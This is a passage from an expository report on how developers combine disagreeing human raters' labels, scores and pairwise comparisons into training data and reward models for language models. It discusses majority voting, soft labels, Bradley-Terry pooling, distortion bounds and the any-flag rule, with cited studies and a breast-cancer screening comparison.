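Another theorem, proved by Kenneth May in 1952, supports majority voting on grounds of fairness. When there are two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any single voter break a tie by changing sides. But a developer may not want to treat "flawed" and "fine" alike. Missing dangerous medical advice does more harm than marking down a harmless answer, which is a reason to treat an answer as flawed even when fewer than half of the raters call it that.

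### Whom the majority overrules

Several studies suggest that outvoted raters are not scattered at random, so their losses may not even out over a large dataset. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters' labels with the merged labels in a sentiment dataset. Many raters agreed only weakly with the merged labels. Average agreement was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread of about 0.26 within each group.

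In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant examined safety ratings from demographically diverse people. They found that the ratings varied with combinations of raters' demographic traits and contradicted one another. They also found that existing aggregation methods erased the demographic differences without removing the contradictions.

Majority voting can leave contradictions in a dataset. Three of the panel's five members flag the third response. If a developer has three randomly chosen members rate each of many responses exactly like it, the majority will label 70% of them flawed and 30% fine. Each label looks settled, but the dataset contains opposite labels for the same flaw.

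An outvoted objection can also be a mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes fitting a separate model to each DICES rater's labels to infer what that rater objected to. The method identified viewpoints that a majority vote would suppress, but it also showed that raters had misread the task and were judging the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's final reply. Users in DICES were deliberately provoking the chatbot, so a rater who made this mistake could flag a good reply.

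### Hate speech or merely offensive?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for threshold disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of posts in the training set.

In the test set, the raters disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), the split was between hate speech and offensive, and on the rest at least one rater chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hate speech and offensive. It does, but only modestly, since an even spread across the three possible two-way splits would put about a third of the disagreements at each.

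Muhumuza and colleagues also report that raters disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, compared with 50.5% of hate speech and 35.5% of normal posts. The higher rate for offensive posts is partly expected, because "offensive" is the middle category and raters who reject it can choose either "normal" or "hate speech".

The highlighted words are better evidence. For each pair of raters, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. Among pairs in which one rater chose "hate speech" and the other "offensive", this overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% and above 0.5 for 58.2%. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Average overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.59) and pairs who agreed (0.57). Most of these raters evidently reacted to the same words but drew the line in different places, as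 the raters on the panel did. The overlap does not rule out occasion noise, though, because a rater might highlight the same slur tomorrow and choose the other label.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which recorded a two-to-one split as 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labeled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged those outputs to make its final prediction.

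| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate output per rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy at the hate/offensive boundary | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong at the boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

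Soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy at the boundary, and separate outputs reduced it. Muhumuza and colleagues therefore argue that training cannot solve the problem and that developers must change how they collect ratings, for example by replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm.

The accuracy figures are weak support for that argument. A prediction seems to count as correct when it matches the majority label, so a model that had learned the outvoted rater's view would be marked wrong. No model could score highly on these posts anyway. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. The chance that three random raters split two to one for hate speech is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance of the opposite split is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288. Hate speech is therefore the majority label in 60% of the two-to-one splits.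 A model that predicted the exact division of opinion and always gave the more popular answer would still be right only 60% of the time, which is about what the classifiers achieved at the boundary.

The confidence figures matter more for a reward model, because a developer trains on the score and not just the most likely label. When the classifier trained on majority labels was wrong at the boundary, its average confidence was 71%. This fell to 64.8% with soft labels and 49.5% with separate outputs. Less confidence in the wrong label leaves more probability for the others, so the score may still reflect some of the outvoted judgment even when the top label stays the same.

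With three raters per post, nobody can tell which disagreements reflect a real division of opinion. If raters at large were evenly divided about a post, three chosen at random would disagree 75% of the time. If 90% of raters would choose the same label, three chosen at random would still disagree 27% of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split might mean only that one person misread the post.

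### Soft labels elsewhere

Other studies have had better results with soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority labels on three datasets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other. It stayed about the same on politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. On all three datasets, soft labels made the model's predictions fit the spread of votes more closely. The paper reports an average improvement in fit of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The other two datasets improved by 13% and 16%, so the average across all three is about 20%.

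*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy. On a set of ambiguous images, soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points beyond the gain from correcting the majority labels.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) summarizes a large 2025 comparison in which training on soft labels and training on each person's judgment separately both beat more complicated methods. But it cautions that a good fit to the spread of votes doesn't guarantee good decisions. Even if a model correctly predicts that 20% of raters will object to a response, the developer still has to decide whether 20% is too many.

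### What a mean keeps and loses

Graded scores let raters say how bad a flaw is, and a mean keeps some of that information. Ali and colleagues tested how much this helps by collapsing five-point ratings to three points or two before training. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, training with five points reduced the models' toxicity by 0.242, three points by 0.225 and two points by 0.198. Part of the difference could come from lost data, because the two-point version left out every "neutral" rating.

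One severe objection can produce the same mean as several mild ones. On a 0–4 scale of harm, scores of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.8, and so do scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first set might belong to a response with a dangerous drug dose that only a nurse noticed, and the second to a response with a slightly brusque tone. A developer who stores only the mean can't tell the two apart. The median, the closest equivalent of a majority vote for graded scores, gives the nurse's objection even less weight, because it is 0 for the dangerous dose and 1 for the brusque tone.

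Averaging also assumes that every step on the scale matters equally. A developer who thinks the step from 3 to 4 matters more than the step from 0 to 1 can transform the scores before averaging them. Squaring them, for example, gives a mean of 3.2 for the dangerous dose and 0.8 for the brusque tone. But squaring would also give more weight to a single rater's baseless 4.

If scores mean the same thing to every rater, choosing the response with the best mean score maximizes expected utility. Training on pooled comparisons does not generally do this. But raters have a reason to exaggerate their scores, which would break that condition. Suppose a strict rater honestly scores a response 40 on a 0–100 scale of harm and four others score it 10. The mean is 16. If the strict rater reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 28, while the median stays at 10. On this scale, one rater can move the mean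 by up to 20 points in a panel of five and up to 33 in a panel of three.

Raters can also distort an average unintentionally. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a PRISM participant who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. That spread could shift a three-person mean by 30 points.

### Adjusting for each rater's strictness

Some raters score more harshly than others without meaning to influence the result. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations as major or minor. Raters who judged the same translations often gave very different distributions of scores. After inspecting the data, Riley and colleagues suspected that most of the difference came from harshness, with one rater calling an error minor where another called it major.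 Harsh raters give larger penalties, so they can dominate a ranking based on mean scores.

A common remedy is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores before averaging. *MCIQA-2K* (2026), a dataset of ratings of colorized images, uses the standard formula:

z-score = (rater's score − rater's average score) ÷ standard deviation of rater's scores

Suppose a strict rater gives three responses harm scores of 2, 3 and 4, while a tolerant rater gives them 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting each rater's average turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1, so the developer can no longer see that the strict rater considered even the best response somewhat harmful.

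How much this conversion matters depends on which raters judged which responses. If every rater judges every response, subtracting each rater's average shifts all the responses' means by the same amount, so the gaps between them, which drive training, stay the same. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation changes the gaps, because it gives raters who use a wide range of scores less influence per point. On the panel of five, the combined effect is small. The second response sits 20% of the way from the first to the fourth before the conversion and 21% afterward, so the strictest rater's objection still has an effect.

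When raters judge different responses, the adjustment keeps a response from losing points merely because it went to a strict rater. But it can also remove real differences between responses. A rater whose batch contained unusually bad responses will have a high average harm score, and the adjustment will correct for it as if the rater were strict.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used percentiles to train a reward model for written critiques of edited images. Five trained raters scored the critiques from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped one who gave mostly high scores with almost no variation. They replaced each remaining score with its percentile among that rater's own scores, then averaged the percentiles. Tied scores each got the midpoint of the range they occupied. These averages predicted a held-out rater's scores slightly better than averages of raw scores or z-scores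 did.

Percentiles make a flag from a tolerant rater count for more. The strictest member of the panel flags three of the four responses, so that rater's flag puts a response at the 62.5th percentile of harm. The two most tolerant members flag one response each, so a flag from either puts a response at the 87.5th. This weighting is sensible if raters differ only in strictness, because a tolerant rater's objection is then evidence of a more serious flaw, but it is a mistake if the rater who flags more is catching flaws that the others miss.

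Riley and colleagues tried an adjustment for that possibility. They suspected that expert translators rarely mark errors that aren't there but differ in how many real errors they catch. So after equalizing the raters' averages, they gave more weight to raters who had marked more errors. The number of errors marked measures discernment only if they were right, since a careless rater can also mark many.

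Riley and colleagues recommended z-scores only weakly, because the clearest gains came in studies that were badly designed in other ways. They more strongly recommended having the same rater judge every system's translation of a given text. A strict rater then penalizes all of the translations, and much of the strictness cancels out without any adjustment. The same design would suit a developer comparing several responses to one prompt. But they tested only whether a repeated study would rank the systems in the same order, and a panel that consistently missed a subtle flaw could pass that test.

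### Five ways to prepare the same ratings

Ali and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how these choices affect a language model. They prepared toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version, and compared the models' toxicity with that of the same models without the extra training.

| Preparation of the ratings | Labels for training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
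| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Rounded average | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | roughly 260 | −0.039 |

The last number of labels is an estimate, based on Ali and colleagues' finding that raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

The amount of training data probably explains little of the gap between majority voting and keeping every rating, even though keeping every rating gave the models three times as many labels. Averaging used one label per item, as majority voting did, and reduced toxicity by 0.071 more. Keeping every rating instead of the rounded average tripled the number of labels but reduced toxicity by only a further 0.013. The number of training examples may not have matched the number of labels exactly, because the training method learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.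 A lack of data may explain much of the poor result for full agreement, which discarded about 85% of the items.

The way Ali and colleagues ran the majority vote is a likelier explanation. Their raters chose among five answers, and each item had about three raters. When an item had only two raters and they disagreed, or three raters gave three different answers, no answer had a majority, and the researchers broke the tie at random. Many of the "majority" labels were therefore one person's opinion, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater's score. If three raters answer 1, 3 and 5, the average is always 3, but a random tie-break could produce any of the three. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting on a five-point scale with few raters, but weaker evidence against it for yes-or-no flags from a panel of five, where ties cannot happen.

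Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses for toxicity. Two human experts checked 50 of them and agreed with it 85% of the time on average, though with so small a sample that figure could easily be off by ten points. The same judge scored every version, so general strictness or leniency would not explain the differences between them. A bias could explain them if it favored something that averaging produced and majority voting did not, such as blander writing. Any drop in toxicity also counted as a success, so a model that avoided harmless subjects could score well.

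Averaging achieved about 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating. The results were probably close because a single model trained on every rating learns something near their average, an equivalence that *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows for classifiers. The equivalence is only approximate for Ali and colleagues, who rounded their averages and used a different training method. Keeping every rating mainly helps a developer who wants to combine them differently later.

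## Pooling pairwise comparisons

Developers who fit one reward model to many raters' pooled comparisons are in effect using a voting rule. The formula that turns choices into scores determines the rule.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the basic version, in which the chance that a rater picks one of two responses is its share of their combined strength. A response three times as strong as its rival therefore wins 75% of the time. A reward model's score r is the logarithm of the strength, so the formula becomes:

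P(a beats b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

How often a is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, a is chosen 50% of the time, with a gap of 1, 73%, and with a gap of 3, 95%.

To fit the scores, the developer minimizes a loss, which for one comparison is:

loss = −log P(the chosen response beats the rejected one)

The loss is close to zero when the scores made the rater's choice look likely, and large when they made it look unlikely.

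With only two responses, the result is easy to work out. Suppose a share p of all comparisons favors the first response. The average loss is −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P), which is lowest when P equals p. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled vote:

fitted gap = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

This formula has no term for who cast which vote. A 60% share produces the same gap whether every rater picks the first response 60% of the time or 60% of the raters always pick it.

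Most pairs are compared only once, so the reward model pools votes across many pairs, to the extent that it treats them as similar.

### One discerning rater in five

In an invented example, raters compare a clean response with one that has a subtle flaw. One rater in five notices the flaw and always rejects the flawed response. The rest don't notice it.

If those four choose at random, they pick the flawed response half the time. Its pooled share is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the gap is log(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = −0.41. The discerning rater decides which response scores higher, because the other raters' choices cancel out. But the penalty is much weaker than the −4.6 it would have been if all five raters had noticed the flaw and rejected the response 99% of the time.

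The four may prefer the flawed response, as people often do when the flaw is flattery. If they favor it with probability q, it wins 0.8q of the pooled comparisons. Once q exceeds 62.5%, that share is more than half, and the reward model scores the flawed response higher. The threshold is 56% with one discerning rater in ten and 71% with three in ten.

Training then magnifies the gap by the rule given earlier: the log-odds shift by the reward gap divided by the penalty strength. Since the gap here is the log-odds of the pooled vote, the rule becomes:

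odds after training = odds before × (odds of the pooled vote)^(1 ÷ penalty strength)

The table assumes a penalty strength of 0.1, which raises the vote's odds to the tenth power, and a starting model that gives the flawed response 5% of the time.

| How often the other four favor the flawed response | Pooled vote for it | Fitted gap | Flawed responses after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 0.1% |
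| 60% | 48% | −0.08 | 2.3% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 70% | 56% | +0.24 | 37% |
| 80% | 64% | +0.58 | 94% |

The discerning rater's vote makes the flaw less common. If the fifth rater had been like the other four, a 70% preference for the flawed response would have made 99.6% of responses flawed instead of 37%. But a moderate shift in the others' preference, from 60% to 80%, takes the flaw from rare to nearly universal. The discerning rater can do nothing more to prevent this, because they already reject the flawed response every time.

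### Many responses and the Borda count

With more than two responses, one set of scores usually can't match every pairwise vote, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if all pairs are equally likely to come up and there is unlimited data, the fitted scores rank the responses by *Borda count*, a response's average chance of beating the others.

The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, the scores must predict as many total wins for each response as it actually had, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins because it has a better chance against every opponent. So the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. If the developer also penalizes large scores, the equality needs a small correction, but the ranking result still holds.

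The Borda count can favor a discerning minority. Suppose five raters rank six responses: one charming but flawed, one clean and four dull. Four raters put the charming response first, the clean one second and the dull ones last. The discerning rater puts the clean response first and the charming one last. The clean response wins by one point.

| Response | Share preferring it to the charming one | Share preferring it to the clean one | Share preferring it to each dull one | Borda count |
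| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charming | – | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Clean | 20% | – | 100% | 0.84 |

The charming response beats every other response by four votes to one, yet pooled training gives the clean one a higher score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head vote. Here the failure helps the discerning rater, who could show how bad the charming response's flaw was by ranking four dull responses above it.

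That help is unreliable because it depends on which other responses the developer included. With only one dull response in the set, the charming response keeps its count of 0.80 and the clean one falls to 0.60. The ranking has reversed even though no rater has changed their mind. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an enormous range of responses, which shifts as training changes the model. The developer's choice of which responses to compare is therefore part of the aggregation rule.

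Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on real data. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained standard reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, while the model trained on both did so on 25.1%. A developer couldn't have just used the harmlessness model instead, because it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness (49.5% accuracy, against 68.2% for the combined model). The raters in this dataset disagreed because they had different instructions, but the reward model had no information about who had which instructions, just as it has none about which raters are discerning.

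### Why strong objections lose weight

The Borda count differs from *expected utility*, the average of how much each rater values a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that makes the difference visible, assuming that raters always choose the response they value more:

Borda count = average over raters of the percentile at which each rater places the response

Pooling comparisons therefore automatically replaces each rater's values with ranks, as the percentile adjustment for harsh raters is designed to do. This compresses the extremes. If a rater's values follow a bell curve, an average response is at the 50th percentile, a response one standard deviation below average is at the 16th, and a response two standard deviations below is at the 2nd. A response four standard deviations below average is only about two percentile points lower than the response at two.

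In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of the students are from high-income families and lose 1 point of value each from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant raises average value by 3.2 points, but it wins only 20% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower than leaving the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and they don't conclude that developers should generally give strong preferences more weight. A rater who hates exclamation marks may feel as strongly as a nurse who sees a wrong dose, and a rule based on strength of feeling would then give their preferences equal weight.

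Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, reach a similar result for raters whose choices are noisy. Under certain assumptions about the data, the standard fit gives a weighted average of the raters' preferences, in which each rater's weight is the variance of that rater's choices, so raters who waver get more weight than raters who choose confidently. In their example, 70% of users mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it, and the fitted score favors the option however strong the opposition becomes.

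They go too far in adding that the most confident raters are ignored in the limit. In their own example, the opponents still reduce the option's pooled vote from 73% to 51%. As a preference gets stronger, its weight shrinks in about the same proportion, so the rater's influence, which is the product of the two, levels off instead of falling to zero. The discerning rater's influence in the panel of five also had a ceiling.

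### When comparisons are enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches expected utility if raters disagree in the same way about every response. Specifically, the differences between individual raters' values for a response and the average value for it must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. That distribution must also not be too unusual, a condition that a normal distribution meets.

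A flaw that one rater in five notices violates the condition, because raters disagree sharply about responses that contain it and hardly at all about those that don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher expected utility in every pair.

A better way of fitting the data can't always solve the problem, because the data may lack the necessary information. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the low-income students gained 2 points instead of 20. Mentioning the grant would then lower average value by 0.4 points, but every student would make the same choices. An algorithm that learns only from the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from anonymous comparisons,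 however many there are, will fail to rank responses correctly by expected utility for some population.

A method can learn more if each rater makes more than one choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices can't reveal what types of rater a population contains, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Such rankings show which preferences occur together in the same person, but not how strong those preferences are.

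### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as *distortion*. This is the best average value any policy could give users, divided by the average value the trained model gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means users could get only half the achievable average value.

In their model, each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number β sets how reliably choices follow values. They suggest 4.6 as an example, which means that a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

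(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4.6 this is about 2.34.

The proof uses a minority much like the discerning rater. With illustrative numbers, 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. In a comparison with any other response, the minority picks the special response 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, so it gets 50% of the pooled vote. Every other pair is also a tie. The special response has 2.3 times the average value of any other, but because every comparison is a tie, no method can find it except by luck.

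Pooled Bradley-Terry training does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most with β squared. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later lowered the upper limit to exactly twice the minimum, or 4.69 in the example.

Those limits apply when the trained model is free to give any response. In practice, training keeps the model close to its starting point, and the distortion of pooled training can then grow exponentially with β. This happens when raters mostly compare responses that the model will hardly ever give. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never produces, so the real choice is between two others. Their scores then depend mainly on how often each loses to the popular response. A tiny group of enthusiasts can make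 one lose slightly less often, and so score higher, even though the other has far more value on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion is when raters compare responses drawn from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in a pairwise vote, instead of fitting scores. It achieves the minimum of 2.34 with or without the limit on drift.

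Nash learning wouldn't protect the discerning rater, though. With two responses, it favors whichever gets more than half of the pooled vote, so the tipping point is still 62.5%. Among the six responses ranked earlier, it would choose the charming one, which pooled training had passed over. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues has the same limitation. It changes the loss so that only the order of the scores counts, and it recovers the expected-utility ranking if disagreement is symmetric around the average. Disagreement over a flaw that repels one rater in five and mildly pleases the rest is not symmetric. In a simulation with artificial personas modeled on real users, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

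Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model answer different users differently. Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and achieves the minimum distortion for all of them at once with only one comparison per user. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case, so typical losses may be mild, although four coffees are a small test. The method suits differences in taste better than flaws that only some raters can detect, because giving the unobservant group what it prefers would mean giving it the flawed response.

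Distortion has the same problem as a measure, because it assumes that each rater's own valuation is what should be maximized. If four in five raters fail to notice a wrong dose, a model that gives them the wrong dose scores well.

### Recording how strong a preference is

Comparisons omit how strongly a rater prefers one response, so an obvious remedy is to ask. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters say whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better, coded as 1, 2 and 3. They tested two ways of using these labels. The *margin* loss subtracts the label from the score gap before computing the loss, so a stronger preference requires a larger gap. The *scaled* loss multiplies the loss by the label, which is like including a "much better" comparison three times.

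The choice of method matters a great deal to the discerning rater. Suppose that rater always says the clean response is much better, and the other four always call their favorite slightly better. The method then determines how often the four must favor the flawed response before it scores higher.

| Use of the strength labels | Tipping point |
| --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% |
| Margin loss, labels 1 and 3 | 66% |
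| Scaled loss, labels 1 and 3 | 87.5% |
| Scaled loss, labels 1 and 10 | none; the clean response always scores higher |

The last row is plausible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, following an earlier project in which GPT-4o judged the strengths. If one rater in five is discerning, any weight above 4 lets that rater decide every time. The developer chooses how much weight a rater's "much better" carries, and that weight largely determines whose judgment prevails.

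On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, Wang and colleagues' standard and margin versions both scored 91.5, and the scaled version scored 92.7. Nvidia's later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also used the scaled loss. The scaled version's higher score is a reason to use strength labels, but RewardBench accepts only one answer per pair, so it can't show whether a lone rater's objection still affects the reward after pooling.

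The filtering of this dataset would often remove a lone rater's strong preference. As in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair. If four raters called the flawed response slightly better and a fifth called the clean one much better, they would drop the fifth judgment. If there were only three raters, split two to one in the same way, the spread would exceed their limit and they would drop the pair. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. A standard measure of agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over these steps, as expected when disagreements are removed.

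Even without a filter, one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this rating scale by asking whether A's advantage over B is bigger than C's over D. The answers could show that the discerning rater minds the flaw more than a typo, but not that this rater minds it more than the other four enjoy it, which is the comparison that matters for aggregation. The experiments used language models' judgments, so they don't show how consistently people can answer such questions.

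Money might provide a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected over 25,000 answers. They point out that a Bradley-Terry score reflects how certain a preference is rather than how important it is. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake or without dangerous medical advice, so fixing either one changes the score by about the same amount. Amounts of money can distinguish the two improvements, and the labelers reported that giving them took only 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, though some of that advantage is expected because only the first model had learned the scale used in the test.

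Amounts of money are harder to compare between people. A low-income student might offer less for information about the Pell Grant than a rich student would offer for a more elegant answer. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which reduces the effect of wealth but also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. They say they are trying to capture one developer's preferences and aren't proposing a way to combine different people's.

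*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. Evidence reaches the boundary sooner when the preference is strong, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The paper proves that choices and response times together are enough to recover the population's average preference, even when each anonymous rater makes a single choice. This gets around the impossibility result because response times supply the information that comparisons lack.

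The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary, meaning they need equally strong evidence before deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for differing boundaries and for reading time. Their test with real people used choices between payments at different dates, which involve little reading and no hidden flaws. Long responses with subtle flaws are harder. A discerning rater may have to read one twice before noticing that a dose is wrong, and unless the adjustments separate the time spent searching from the time spent deciding, the delay would make a serious objection look weak.

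## Letting the strictest rater decide

Under the *any-flag rule*, also known as max-sensitivity aggregation, a response counts as flawed if at least one rater objects. A lone objection therefore decides the label, whereas majority voting would discard it and averaging would dilute it. On the panel of five, the second response, which only the strictest rater flagged, gets the same label as the fourth, which everybody flagged. The other four raters don't affect any label, because the strictest rater flagged everything they did.

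For graded scores, the equivalent rule takes the lowest quality score or the highest harm score from any rater. In the earlier example, the dangerous dose with harm scores of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 now gets a 4, and the brusque reply with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 gets a 1. This rule gives the nurse's objection full weight, but it would do the same for a baseless 4. A *k-of-n rule* is a compromise that marks a response as flawed if at least k of n raters object. With five raters, k = 1 is the any-flag rule and k = 3 is majority voting. A softer version of the minimum would be a low quantile of the predicted distribution of scores.

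The any-flag rule can let one judge decide almost every result. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three language models to judge answers assertion by assertion. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the assertions, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.1%, barely more than the 21.8-point difference between their pass rates, so Gemini must have failed nearly every assertion that Claude failed, as well as many that Claude passed. Under the any-flag rule, at most 41.7% could pass, regardless of the other two models' verdicts. The benchmark uses a majority vote, which limits the effect of one model's strictness.

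The case for the any-flag rule rests on three premises:

- The flaw that the lone rater sees is real.
- Most raters miss it.
- Missing a flaw costs more than objecting to a clean response.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* helps explain why letting the strictest rater decide seems natural for harm. It describes safety as "one-sided", meaning that a single violation makes a text unsafe, however much harmless content it also contains. But the paper applies this idea to one rater's rules, and extending it to a panel assumes that every rater's rules are correct.

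### Are lone flags right?

Breast-cancer screening is a useful test of the first premise because later diagnoses show which flags were right. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) studied 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either radiologist flagged a mammogram, the two discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for tests.

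| Radiologists who flagged the mammogram | Women | Cancers found after recall | Share with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% |
| Both | 14,204 | 2,327 | 16.4% |

Only one radiologist had flagged 23% of the cancers that screening found, so a rule requiring two flags would have missed them. Yet about 98% of lone flags did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Recalling every flagged woman would have meant recalling 10.3% of participants, but the discussions kept this to 4.1%. The radiologists also made mistakes in these discussions. Women whose flags they dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screening as women whom neither radiologist had flagged. But even if the 340 cancers that appeared after dismissed lone flags are added to the 697 found at screening, only 2.9% of lone flags were followed by cancer.

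A Dutch screening region used the any-flag rule, recalling a woman if either radiologist objected. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports that the second radiologist's flags added 612 recalls to the first radiologist's 2,928. Of those 612, 82 led to cancer diagnoses and 530 were false alarms. Coolen and colleagues considered the extra false alarms acceptable given the additional cancers found.

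About 13% of these additional Dutch flags were right, compared with 1.9% of lone flags in Norway. This is probably because a Dutch flag sends the woman to hospital, while a Norwegian radiologist's flag only starts a discussion, so even a "probably benign" finding counts as a flag. How likely a lone flag is to be right therefore depends on what raters expect it to lead to. A developer who switches to the any-flag rule may also change how often raters flag.

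When raters disagree about a language model's response, there is no equivalent of a biopsy to show who is right. A lone objection may come from a rater misreading the task, a vague guideline or a real difference in values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* recommends quality control for the first, a clearer policy for the second and deliberation for the third. The any-flag rule treats all three as flaws in the response.

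Even when only one rater flags an item, the flag is evidence that the item is unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) sorted the verdicts of three model judges into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, and found that the share of truly unsafe items rose at every level. Part of that rise follows from the method, because the researchers used the unsafe rates to decide which vote patterns to group together.

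### How many flags to require

Suppose five raters each notice a real flaw with probability 0.3 and object to a clean response with probability 0.05, independently of the others. All five miss a flaw with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the any-flag rule catches 83% of flaws.

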